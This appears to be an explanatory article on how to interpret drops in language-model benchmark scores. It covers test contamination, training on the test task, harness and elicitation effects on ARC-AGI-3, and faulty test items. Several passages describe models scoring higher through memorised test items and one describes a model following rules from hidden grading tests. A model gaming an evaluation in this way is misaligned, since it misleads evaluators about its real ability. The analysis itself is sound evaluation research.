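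The Phi and Mistral model families scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k across almost all versions and sizes. The largest drop was 13 points, revised to 8 in a later version of the paper. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Many other models, including frontier models such as GPT and Claude, scored about the same on both tests.

With tests of this size, the difference between a model's two scores has a margin of error of about four points, so chance can't easily explain the largest drops. For smaller drops, consistency within a model family is more convincing than any single result. Every model got the same prompt, with five solved examples from GSM8K's training set. Those examples may have helped slightly more on GSM8K, but that alone wouldn't explain why scores dropped in only some families.

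The frontier models' small drops are weaker evidence that the two tests were equally hard. If GSM1k were harder by 0.3 units of log-odds, a model that scored 95% on GSM8K would lose less than two points, while one that scored 60% would lose more than seven. Human solve rates and mid-range models whose scores did not fall are better evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate GSM8K's own problems. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops. The squared rank correlation was 0.32, so the models' ranking on one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in their ranking on the other. Memorised problems therefore seem to explain part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen the model version that scored best on the benchmark, which is a form of adaptive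 overfitting.

They give two possible reasons for the frontier models' small drops. The developers may have been more careful to keep test items out of the training data, or the models may have been able to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. In the second case, even heavy contamination could cause drops too small to detect.

Many of the models with the largest drops could still solve new problems. If a model scores 13 points lower on a matched test, its old score was 13 points too high, and its new score is a fair measure of how well it solves school-level problems.

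### AIME 2024 and 2025

Mathematics competitions provide new problems every year, so researchers don't have to write their own. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year, and its 2024 problems were online before developers trained many of the models later tested on them. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on competitions soon after the problems appeared. It used human competitors' results to account for differences in difficulty between years, and found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024.

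A single model's drop between two years is weak evidence of contamination, because a score of 70% on 30 problems has a margin of error of about 16 points. The evidence comes from many models doing better on the 2024 problems than the human results would predict. The comparison with humans is imperfect, since problems that are hard for students are not always hard for models.

### A controlled experiment on MATH

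Outsiders usually have to infer what was in a released model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training their own models. They used five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set to the training text. The test set has 5,000 competition math problems, and a model has to write out a solution to each instead of picking from a list of options.

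With up to about 10 copies of the test problems in the training data, scores stayed near those of the uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, they jumped almost to the maximum. The researchers then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one that changed only the wording and one that changed only the numbers. Scores on both were practically zero for every model size and every number of copies listed, up to 316. The contaminated models had learned to recite solutions but hadn't learned any mathematics that helped with even slightly different problems.

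The drop to zero would be less extreme in a large model. These small models could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination, so in the formula above, p was close to 0 and the drop was close to q.

The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to large models either. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest. A few accidental copies among trillions of tokens would make up a far smaller share. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

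Even a single copy of the test in the training data made the reference solutions much more predictable to almost all the models, but it hardly changed their scores. Evidence that a model has seen a test is therefore not enough to show that its score is inflated, a distinction that Zhang and colleagues also make.

Training the model on more fresh text after it saw the test items also reduced the inflation. So did raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 2 in models with little contamination, but by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. One wrong word at a critical point makes a recited solution fail, and longer solutions have more places where this can happen. Two evaluators who use different temperatures could therefore report very different drops for the same contaminated model.

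### Base models that recite test items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests for contamination in four released base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt.

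Under the matching rule, an item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the options or context, and the reference answer. The model's text could differ in capitalization and spacing, but paraphrases did not count. For HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution rather than a different working program. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out several HumanEval problems in their original order, including a misspelling of "example".

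The table shows the percentage of items that each model reproduced on six of the 20 benchmarks. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and OpenBookQA tests basic science facts combined with common sense.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
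| GPQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average score, all 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Adjusted average | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The researchers calculated the adjusted average by marking every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last, while DeepSeek lost 1.5.

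The adjusted score is a lower bound on what the model would have scored without the detected leaks, because it might have solved some of those items anyway. For ERNIE this bound is very loose. The published figures allow a separate calculation of its accuracy on the items it reproduced and on the rest:

| Benchmark | Items it reproduced | Other items | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92% | 87% | 17% |
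| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 14% |
| GPQA | 76% | 50% | 33% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE solved 87% of the problems it did not reproduce, so its real level is probably much closer to 87% than to 17%. The clearest case of inflation is GPQA, where ERNIE scored 26 points higher on the questions it reproduced than on the others. Its 50% on the others is about what DeepSeek and MiMo scored on the whole test. The reproduced questions may happen to be easier, and the other models' accuracy on them would be a good check.

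Leaving out the reproduced items on all 20 benchmarks, instead of marking them wrong, gives ERNIE an average of about 84, still the highest of the four models. So its fall to last place doesn't show that it is the weakest. But 84 is probably too high, because a model that has memorised 80% of a test set, in order, was very likely trained on the rest too, even if it can't reproduce it.

The strict rule misses some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough grading and, in many cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the reference solutions did not match. When only the question had to match, ERNIE's adjusted average fell to 60.93. An adjusted score is therefore a lower bound only with respect to the leaks the method finds, and a benchmark with no matches may still be contaminated.

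Some matches are also false. WinoGrande, a pronoun test, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without ever having seen it. For each of the four models, between 12% and 15% of this test counted as leaked. These matches account for about a third of DeepSeek's small loss.

### Hidden tests for coding agents

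Contamination can take a different form in benchmarks for coding agents, because hidden tests often grade the result. OpenAI said it abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of faulty grading tests and leaks into training data.

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises a report by R40 Research (2026), which found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were in its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the old rule. The edit is a good test because a model that remembers the hidden tests will behave differently from one that only reads its instructions, much as HANS separated word matching from understanding a sentence.

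A repeat of the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave a similar result. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers instead asked the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

Some of these cases are probably good guesses. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact pitch ranges for the four voices that the hidden test checked. But music textbooks give standard ranges for these voices, so the model could have learned them without seeing the test. A physics task offers better evidence of exposure. The model gave a physical reason for an extra correction but left it out on the grounds that the instructions prohibited it. The instructions contained no such rule, and the hidden test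 accepted the value without the correction. Good guesses should also be about as common in both versions of Kimi, so they don't easily explain the difference between the versions.

### MaxxBench

MaxxBench's small changes to DeepSWE tasks lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score by 13.3 points, to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 15.8 points, to 68.0%. Lo and Lo say the pattern is consistent with training aimed at DeepSWE, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

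A uniform increase in difficulty, with no memorised tasks, could have produced both drops. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.63 in log-odds. If the altered tasks were harder by that amount for every model, Kimi would have scored about 73%, five points above its actual 68%. But each model attempted each altered task only twice, so Kimi's score has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points, which is larger than the five-point gap.

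Contamination is also less likely for DeepSWE than for many other coding tests. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's maker, Datacurve, wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public software projects involved, so the solutions did not reach the web through those projects. Developers could still train on similar tasks, or on DeepSWE itself after its release.

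A stronger version of the experiment would include changes that make tasks easier, such as removing a requirement. If scores still fell, extra difficulty could not be the cause. A set of newly written tasks, matched to DeepSWE as GSM1k was matched to GSM8K, would show whether an agent does well only on the familiar tasks. Even if no model has memorised anything, MaxxBench still measures something useful, because a programmer who can do a task should usually also be able to do it with lowercase filenames.

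### Training on the test task

Training can prepare a model for a benchmark without including any of the benchmark's items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how much this contributes to the progress of newer models. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer material to the pretraining text or choosing the mixture of training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but think it distorts comparisons between models.

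They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around that time. They then fitted this formula, apart from random error, to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of blind guessing. The constant c is the point where scores begin to rise above guessing, and α sets how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

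The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. The older models, some of which had scored at the level of guessing, improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead vanished. The remaining θ was small and not statistically significant.

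A further experiment supports the idea that the newer models had simply had more of this training already. The researchers took only older models and trained copies of them on the same task data. The copies gained a lead over the originals similar to the one the newer models had had, and the lead disappeared once both groups had received the extra training.

The second experiment used ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag. Researchers usually score these tests by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text, without showing it a list of options. The newer models had no apparent advantage under this scoring. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, since the questions were the same,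 so the advantage probably came from practice with multiple-choice questions.

Training on test-like tasks complicates the interpretation of a score drop, because a successor can change the format along with the difficulty. Models trained on tasks in the old format then lose their advantage over other models, so their larger drop is not evidence that they memorised test items. A successor with a familiar format may preserve the advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on the test task also affected results on five newer benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro.

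It is less clear whether the newer models' lead reflected real ability. On MMLU, much of it seems to come from knowing how to handle the format, which is little evidence of a model's knowledge. On GSM8K, the extra training consisted of hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems, and the older models may have caught up by learning the same real mathematical skill from them. The experiment shows that the newer models' advantage can be reproduced with very little computing power compared with pretraining, but not how far that advantage extends to other kinds of mathematics.

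### When training for a test teaches a wider skill

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that a coding agent's higher score on SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, often doesn't show why the model improved. It points out that many papers on new training methods report gains mainly on SWE-bench or a few similar tests. The model may have become better at programming, or only at the format and workflow of those tests.

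*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) offers some evidence of a wider effect. It describes a model trained on coding tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. After training, the model solved tasks in DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and SWE-Marathon that it had previously failed. Its median number of steps also fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

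The original model's failures suggest a reason. In its 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE, it passed a median of 86% of the tests for the requested change. It had often done most of the work but missed a few requirements, and the trained model was better at implementing the entire specification. That thoroughness should help on any coding benchmark that demands complete solutions, including future ones. A modest improvement in thoroughness can also raise the score a lot, because an attempt that passes 86% of the tests still counts as a failure.

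All three benchmarks consist of long software tasks for agents, so gains on them are not yet evidence of broad generalization. Results on tests with different formats and workflows would be more informative.

### Unequal drops on matched items

Contamination usually affects some models more than others, because developers use different training data. If the new items are as hard as the old ones, contamination typically shows up as very different drops among models that had similar scores on the old test. This happened on GSM1k, where some model families lost points at almost every size while many other models kept their scores.

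The models need similar old scores because the same increase in difficulty lowers the scores of weaker and stronger models by different amounts, as on MMLU-Pro. The difficulty must match because harder items can reveal real differences between models that scored about the same on the old test. On FrontierCode 1.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and SWE-2 scored 50.0%. On version 2.0, Cognition measured a drop of 10.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 26.1 for SWE-2. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0, which had scored between 47% and 48% on the old version, lost between 19 and 23 points. GPT-6 Astra may have dropped less because it is better at the larger tasks in version 2.0, so the unequal drops are not evidence that the other models had trained on the old test.

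Comparing scores on two tests can be misleading when their content differs, even if their difficulty is similar. ERNIE scored 59.2% on GPQA, where it had reproduced a third of the questions, and 55.9% on SuperGPQA, a broader set of graduate-level questions with almost no matches. DeepSeek's and MiMo's scores changed by less than one point. ERNIE's three-point drop is in the direction expected from contamination, but it is weak evidence because Hy3-preview scored nine points higher on SuperGPQA than on GPQA, with no detected leaks on GPQA and almost none on SuperGPQA. This suggests that the change of test alone can shift a score by more than three points. Comparing ERNIE's results on the GPQA questions it reproduced with its results on the rest of GPQA is far more informative.

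Researchers also can't tell from unequal drops on matched items whether a model trained on the test items or on close imitations of them. They need more direct evidence, such as a model reciting complete items or following hidden rules. If every model had memorised the same share of the old test, models with similar scores would all lose about the same number of points, as they would if the new test were slightly harder. Human results on both sets of items can then help separate memorisation from added difficulty, as they did for SQuAD.

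## Prompts, harnesses and computing budgets

The prompt, tools, memory and computing budget that researchers give a model, together called elicitation, can change its score by tens of points while its training and the test items stay the same. The answer format can also affect whether an item makes sense. For example, the question "Which of these objects is heaviest?" has no good answer if researchers score each option separately without showing the model the full list.

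Researchers and developers adjust these choices on the tests they already have, so a setting that was harmless on the old test can lower the score on the new one. For example, a harness that deletes the model's reasoning after each answer does no harm when every question stands alone, but it can sharply lower the score on a test made of hundreds of connected moves. In the extended formula from the first section, these losses are part of the elicitation difference.

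### GPT-3 on SuperGLUE

Most models on the SuperGLUE leaderboard had trained on each task's examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues instead put 32 solved examples into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-3, with no further training. GPT-3 averaged 71.8, slightly above BERT's 69.0, but its results were uneven. On COPA, the cause-and-effect task, it scored 92.0% to BERT's 70.6%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, and guessing gives 50%. BERT scored 69.5% on the same task, and T5-11B, with about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 76.9%.

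Brown and colleagues tried several wordings for WiC and none worked well, so GPT-3's low score wasn't due to one bad prompt. But BERT and T5 had trained on thousands of WiC examples. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two other sentence-pair tasks. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 85.4% on RTE and from 40.6% to 89.5% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. A prompted score near chance is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task after training.

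Better prompting helped less on WiC. In *Ask Me Anything* (2022), Arora, Narayan and colleagues rewrote tasks as open questions and combined the answers to several prompts. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored about 61% on WiC's validation questions, compared with about 55% for GPT-3 with ordinary prompts. Both scored far below the fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-3 something new as well as drawing out what it could already do, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. The prompted score measures what GPT-3 could do with 32 examples in its prompt. Comparing that score with a fine-tuned model's score therefore reflects differences in both the models and how they were prepared.

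### o3-mini on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of a few hundred very difficult mathematics problems, some of them faulty. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini in January 2025, it reported that the model solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python. Epoch measured 11% in its own set-up. Chance can't plausibly explain a 21-point gap on a test of that size.

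OpenAI also reported that, without tools, o3-mini solved 9.2% of the problems on the first attempt and 20.0% when it had eight attempts and any correct one counted. Both scores were lower than its score from a single attempt with Python.

However, the model could run Python in Epoch's set-up too, so access to the tool can't fully explain the gap. Epoch has suggested that gaps of this kind may arise because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computing power, or a different subset of the problems. The published scores don't show how much each contributed. Comparing OpenAI's score for o3-mini on an older mathematics test with Epoch's 11% would count this difference in set-up as part of the score drop.

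### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI series offers much better evidence, because its makers have published scores for the same models in different set-ups. Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the series.

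According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%. Late that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to Chollet's figures, quoted in Willison (2024). A 172-fold increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average. That rate is imprecise because the test set had only 100 tasks (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so practice with the format may have helped.

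ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but rules that take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize estimated that the cheaper o3 configuration would score about 4%, more than 70 points below its ARC-AGI-1 score. By December, ARC Prize had measured 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per task. It had also measured 54% at $30 per task for a system by the company Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly.

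ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now both close to saturation. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten of the models listed since June 2026 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 89.2% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder credits the saturation largely to scaffolding, the software around the models. That explanation fits systems like Poetiq's, but ARC Prize tests ordinary models on both benchmarks without a harness or tools, so the models themselves must also have improved.

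Some of the improvement may be specific to the format. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model received the tasks as grids of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. The ARC-AGI-3 paper takes this as a sign that the training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. It suggests that developers could generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on them. If so, part of a score drop on a new format would come from losing the benefit of this training, and changing the harness would not remove it.

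### What ARC-AGI-3 changed

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the single-answer puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) emphasises that the games have no instructions or stated goals. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels.

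The scoring rule changed as well. On ARC-AGI-1 and 2, a score is the share of tasks solved. On ARC-AGI-3, the score for a completed level depends on how many actions the model needed:

level score = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human player needed on a first try, and a is the number the model took. ARC Prize caps the level score slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. ARC Prize also stops the model once it has used five times as many actions as the median human.

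Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as the human baseline scores 40% for the game, while a model that completes all five but takes twice as many actions scores 25%. A model can therefore score low because it never understood the game or because it was slow to understand it.

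Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. The 100% score reported for humans therefore means that people can solve every game; it is not an average score. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the four models that ARC Prize listed, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, the next releases. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, although GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

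### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI's researchers then looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol was playing. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways the official harness made the model forget.

Like other reasoning models, GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before it replies. The harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

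The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so this limit leaves room for at most about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game. If a model played just as efficiently, the harness would have deleted the start of that level before the model finished it.

OpenAI replaced both features. Its version kept the private reasoning and, when the conversation grew too long, summarised the older part, which is called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI changed both settings together in the reported comparison, so their separate effects are unknown.

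The old harness discarded a model's earlier moves. This was not a problem on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, where a model receives a complete task and returns a grid, so it has no earlier moves to remember. The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are games, and a model needs to remember its earlier moves to play them.

### New settings or a new model

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses.

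ARC Prize had tested Astra in two set-ups. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own methods of managing memory, here retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

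| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% also come from different levels of effort. The adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 59.8 at medium effort. More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with effort set to "none". That run presumably had little private reasoning to retain, so much of the benefit may have come from how the adapter preserved the rest of the conversation.

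The better scores also cost less. With the Standard harness, Astra took more actions per game at lower effort, so the lowest-scoring run in the table was the most expensive. Higher spending isn't always a sign that a model had a better chance of scoring well.

These results, and later ones that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from ARC Prize's announcement of 4 December, allow comparisons of the same model in two set-ups:

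| Model | Games | Official or Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction, or adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | Semi-Private | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Leaderboard | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Leaderboard | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |

The Semi-Private set has 55 games that ARC Prize keeps from the public but shows to models through their developers' servers. Faisal doesn't give the reasoning effort for the last two models, so their gains might partly come from a difference in effort, as with Astra's pair.

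The Standard harness scores on the Semi-Private games show the effect of changing the model while keeping the same settings. OpenAI's models scored 0.2% (GPT-5.4), 0.43% (GPT-5.5), 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra). This comparison is slightly less controlled than the first because the official harness may have changed in small ways over those months. ARC Prize's testing policy also limits a run to $10,000, and every Astra run in the table cost more than that. If ARC Prize held the earlier models to the limit, Astra had a larger budget.

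With those reservations, the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 98.6% can be divided between the model and the harness. Changing the model first adds 54.9 points, and then changing the harness adds 35.9. Calculating the split in the other order requires knowing GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Semi-Private games with retained reasoning and compaction, which nobody has published. If the new settings added 25 points, as on the public games, it would have scored about 33%, leaving about 66 points for the new model. If they instead multiplied the score by 2.9, also as on the public games, it would have scored about 22%, leaving about 76 points.

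The new model accounts for more than half of the rise whether the model change or the harness change is counted first, so the headline of Constantin's article is an overstatement. The harness still raised a middling score to a nearly perfect one.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8% also can't show how much harder one set of games is for models in general, because they come from one model. ARC Prize's documents contradict each other about which set is harder. The technical paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the testing policy describes the public games as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are consistent with the technical paper.

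The same figures help to explain the drop from ARC-AGI-2, although its scores measure tasks solved and ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency, so their points aren't equivalent. GPT-5.6 fell from 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 to 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. With better memory it would probably still have fallen by 60 to 70 points, so most of its drop had other causes, such as the need to explore and the penalty for wasted actions. GPT-6 had scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra was about 32 points below that with the Standard harness and slightly above it with the adapter, so practically all of Astra's apparent drop came from the set-up.

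### What the plain harness measured

Before OpenAI published its July experiment, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the model's 7.8% score scandalous given its impressive results elsewhere. OpenAI blamed much of the model's confusion on the harness. Its researchers argued that a benchmark score also reflects choices about settings and prompts, and recommended testing models with the settings that developers use in their products.

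There is a good case for this view. The human testers could remember what they had tried and why, so a model that loses its reasoning after every action has a handicap they didn't have. Retained reasoning and compaction give the model no hints about the games, and OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

ARC Prize's original rule against special harnesses made sense because it wanted to test how models handle unfamiliar problems without help from engineers who know the benchmark. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The ARC-AGI-3 paper concludes that success with a special harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

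The Duke result can also support OpenAI's side. The Duke harness let the model use Python to search the record of its earlier moves, so on the first game Opus 4.6 may have lacked memory more than reasoning ability. The paper had ruled out perception and interface format as the obstacles, but that leaves memory as a possible one. It also predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would eventually be built into the models' own services, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

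Later scores are the best evidence that the Standard harness also measured a real ability. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with it, so a model can do well under those conditions if it plays efficiently and keeps useful notes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was a fair sign that the model couldn't yet do this, but a poor estimate of how well it could learn a game when its reasoning stayed available.

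The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. With the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. In ARC Prize's general results table, which doesn't name the harness, GPT-6.2 has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.7%. Since 97.7% is well above Fable's Standard score, it presumably comes from an adapter. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels.

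A score with the Standard harness measures how well a model handles an unfamiliar game when it must decide for itself what to remember. This score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, or for predicting how a model will do in software that its developer didn't design. A score with the Provider Adapter measures how well the model can learn and play in the conditions its developer recommends. This score is more useful for judging what people could already do with a model, or what risks it poses, because users and attackers can choose the better set-up.

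Scores obtained with harnesses built for the benchmark measure what a model and its engineers can achieve together on this kind of game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test hypotheses about a game's rules in short batches of actions. They record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that persist when the model's context runs out. The system wasn't trained on the test games, so the score reflects learning during play, but engineers had told the agents how to go about it.

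Such scores are harder to interpret when the games are public. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Outsiders can't normally run the Semi-Private games, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. A near-perfect score on those games is therefore informative only if the harness contains no knowledge of them.

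## Errors in the tests

A model can solve a problem and still lose the point because the test is wrong. The answer key may be mistaken, or the question may be ambiguous or lack necessary information. The grader, which can be a program or another language model, may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The test-error difference in the first section's extended formula accounts for these faults.

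### How faults cap a score

Suppose a share e of a test's items is faulty. A model solves a share p of the valid items and gets credit for a share g of the faulty ones. Then:

score = (1 − e)p + e·g

If the faulty items always count as wrong, g is 0 and a perfect model scores 1 − e. If 30% of the items are faulty, it can't score above 70%. If the grader is too lenient, g can be close to 1, and even a weak model gets points for the faulty items.

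Faulty items affect a score drop when the two tests have different shares of them. Suppose a model solves 90% of the valid items on both tests, and faulty items always count as wrong. If 3% of the old items and 30% of the new ones are faulty, the model scores 87.3% on the old test and 63% on the new one, a drop of 24 points with no change in difficulty or ability. A model that solves only 10% of the valid items would drop less than three points, because a faulty key doesn't lower its score on problems it couldn't solve anyway.

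Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level problems, and Tiers 1–3 of somewhat easier ones. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem in January 2026 and re-graded the stored answers. Only GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem.

### Why harder tests collect faults

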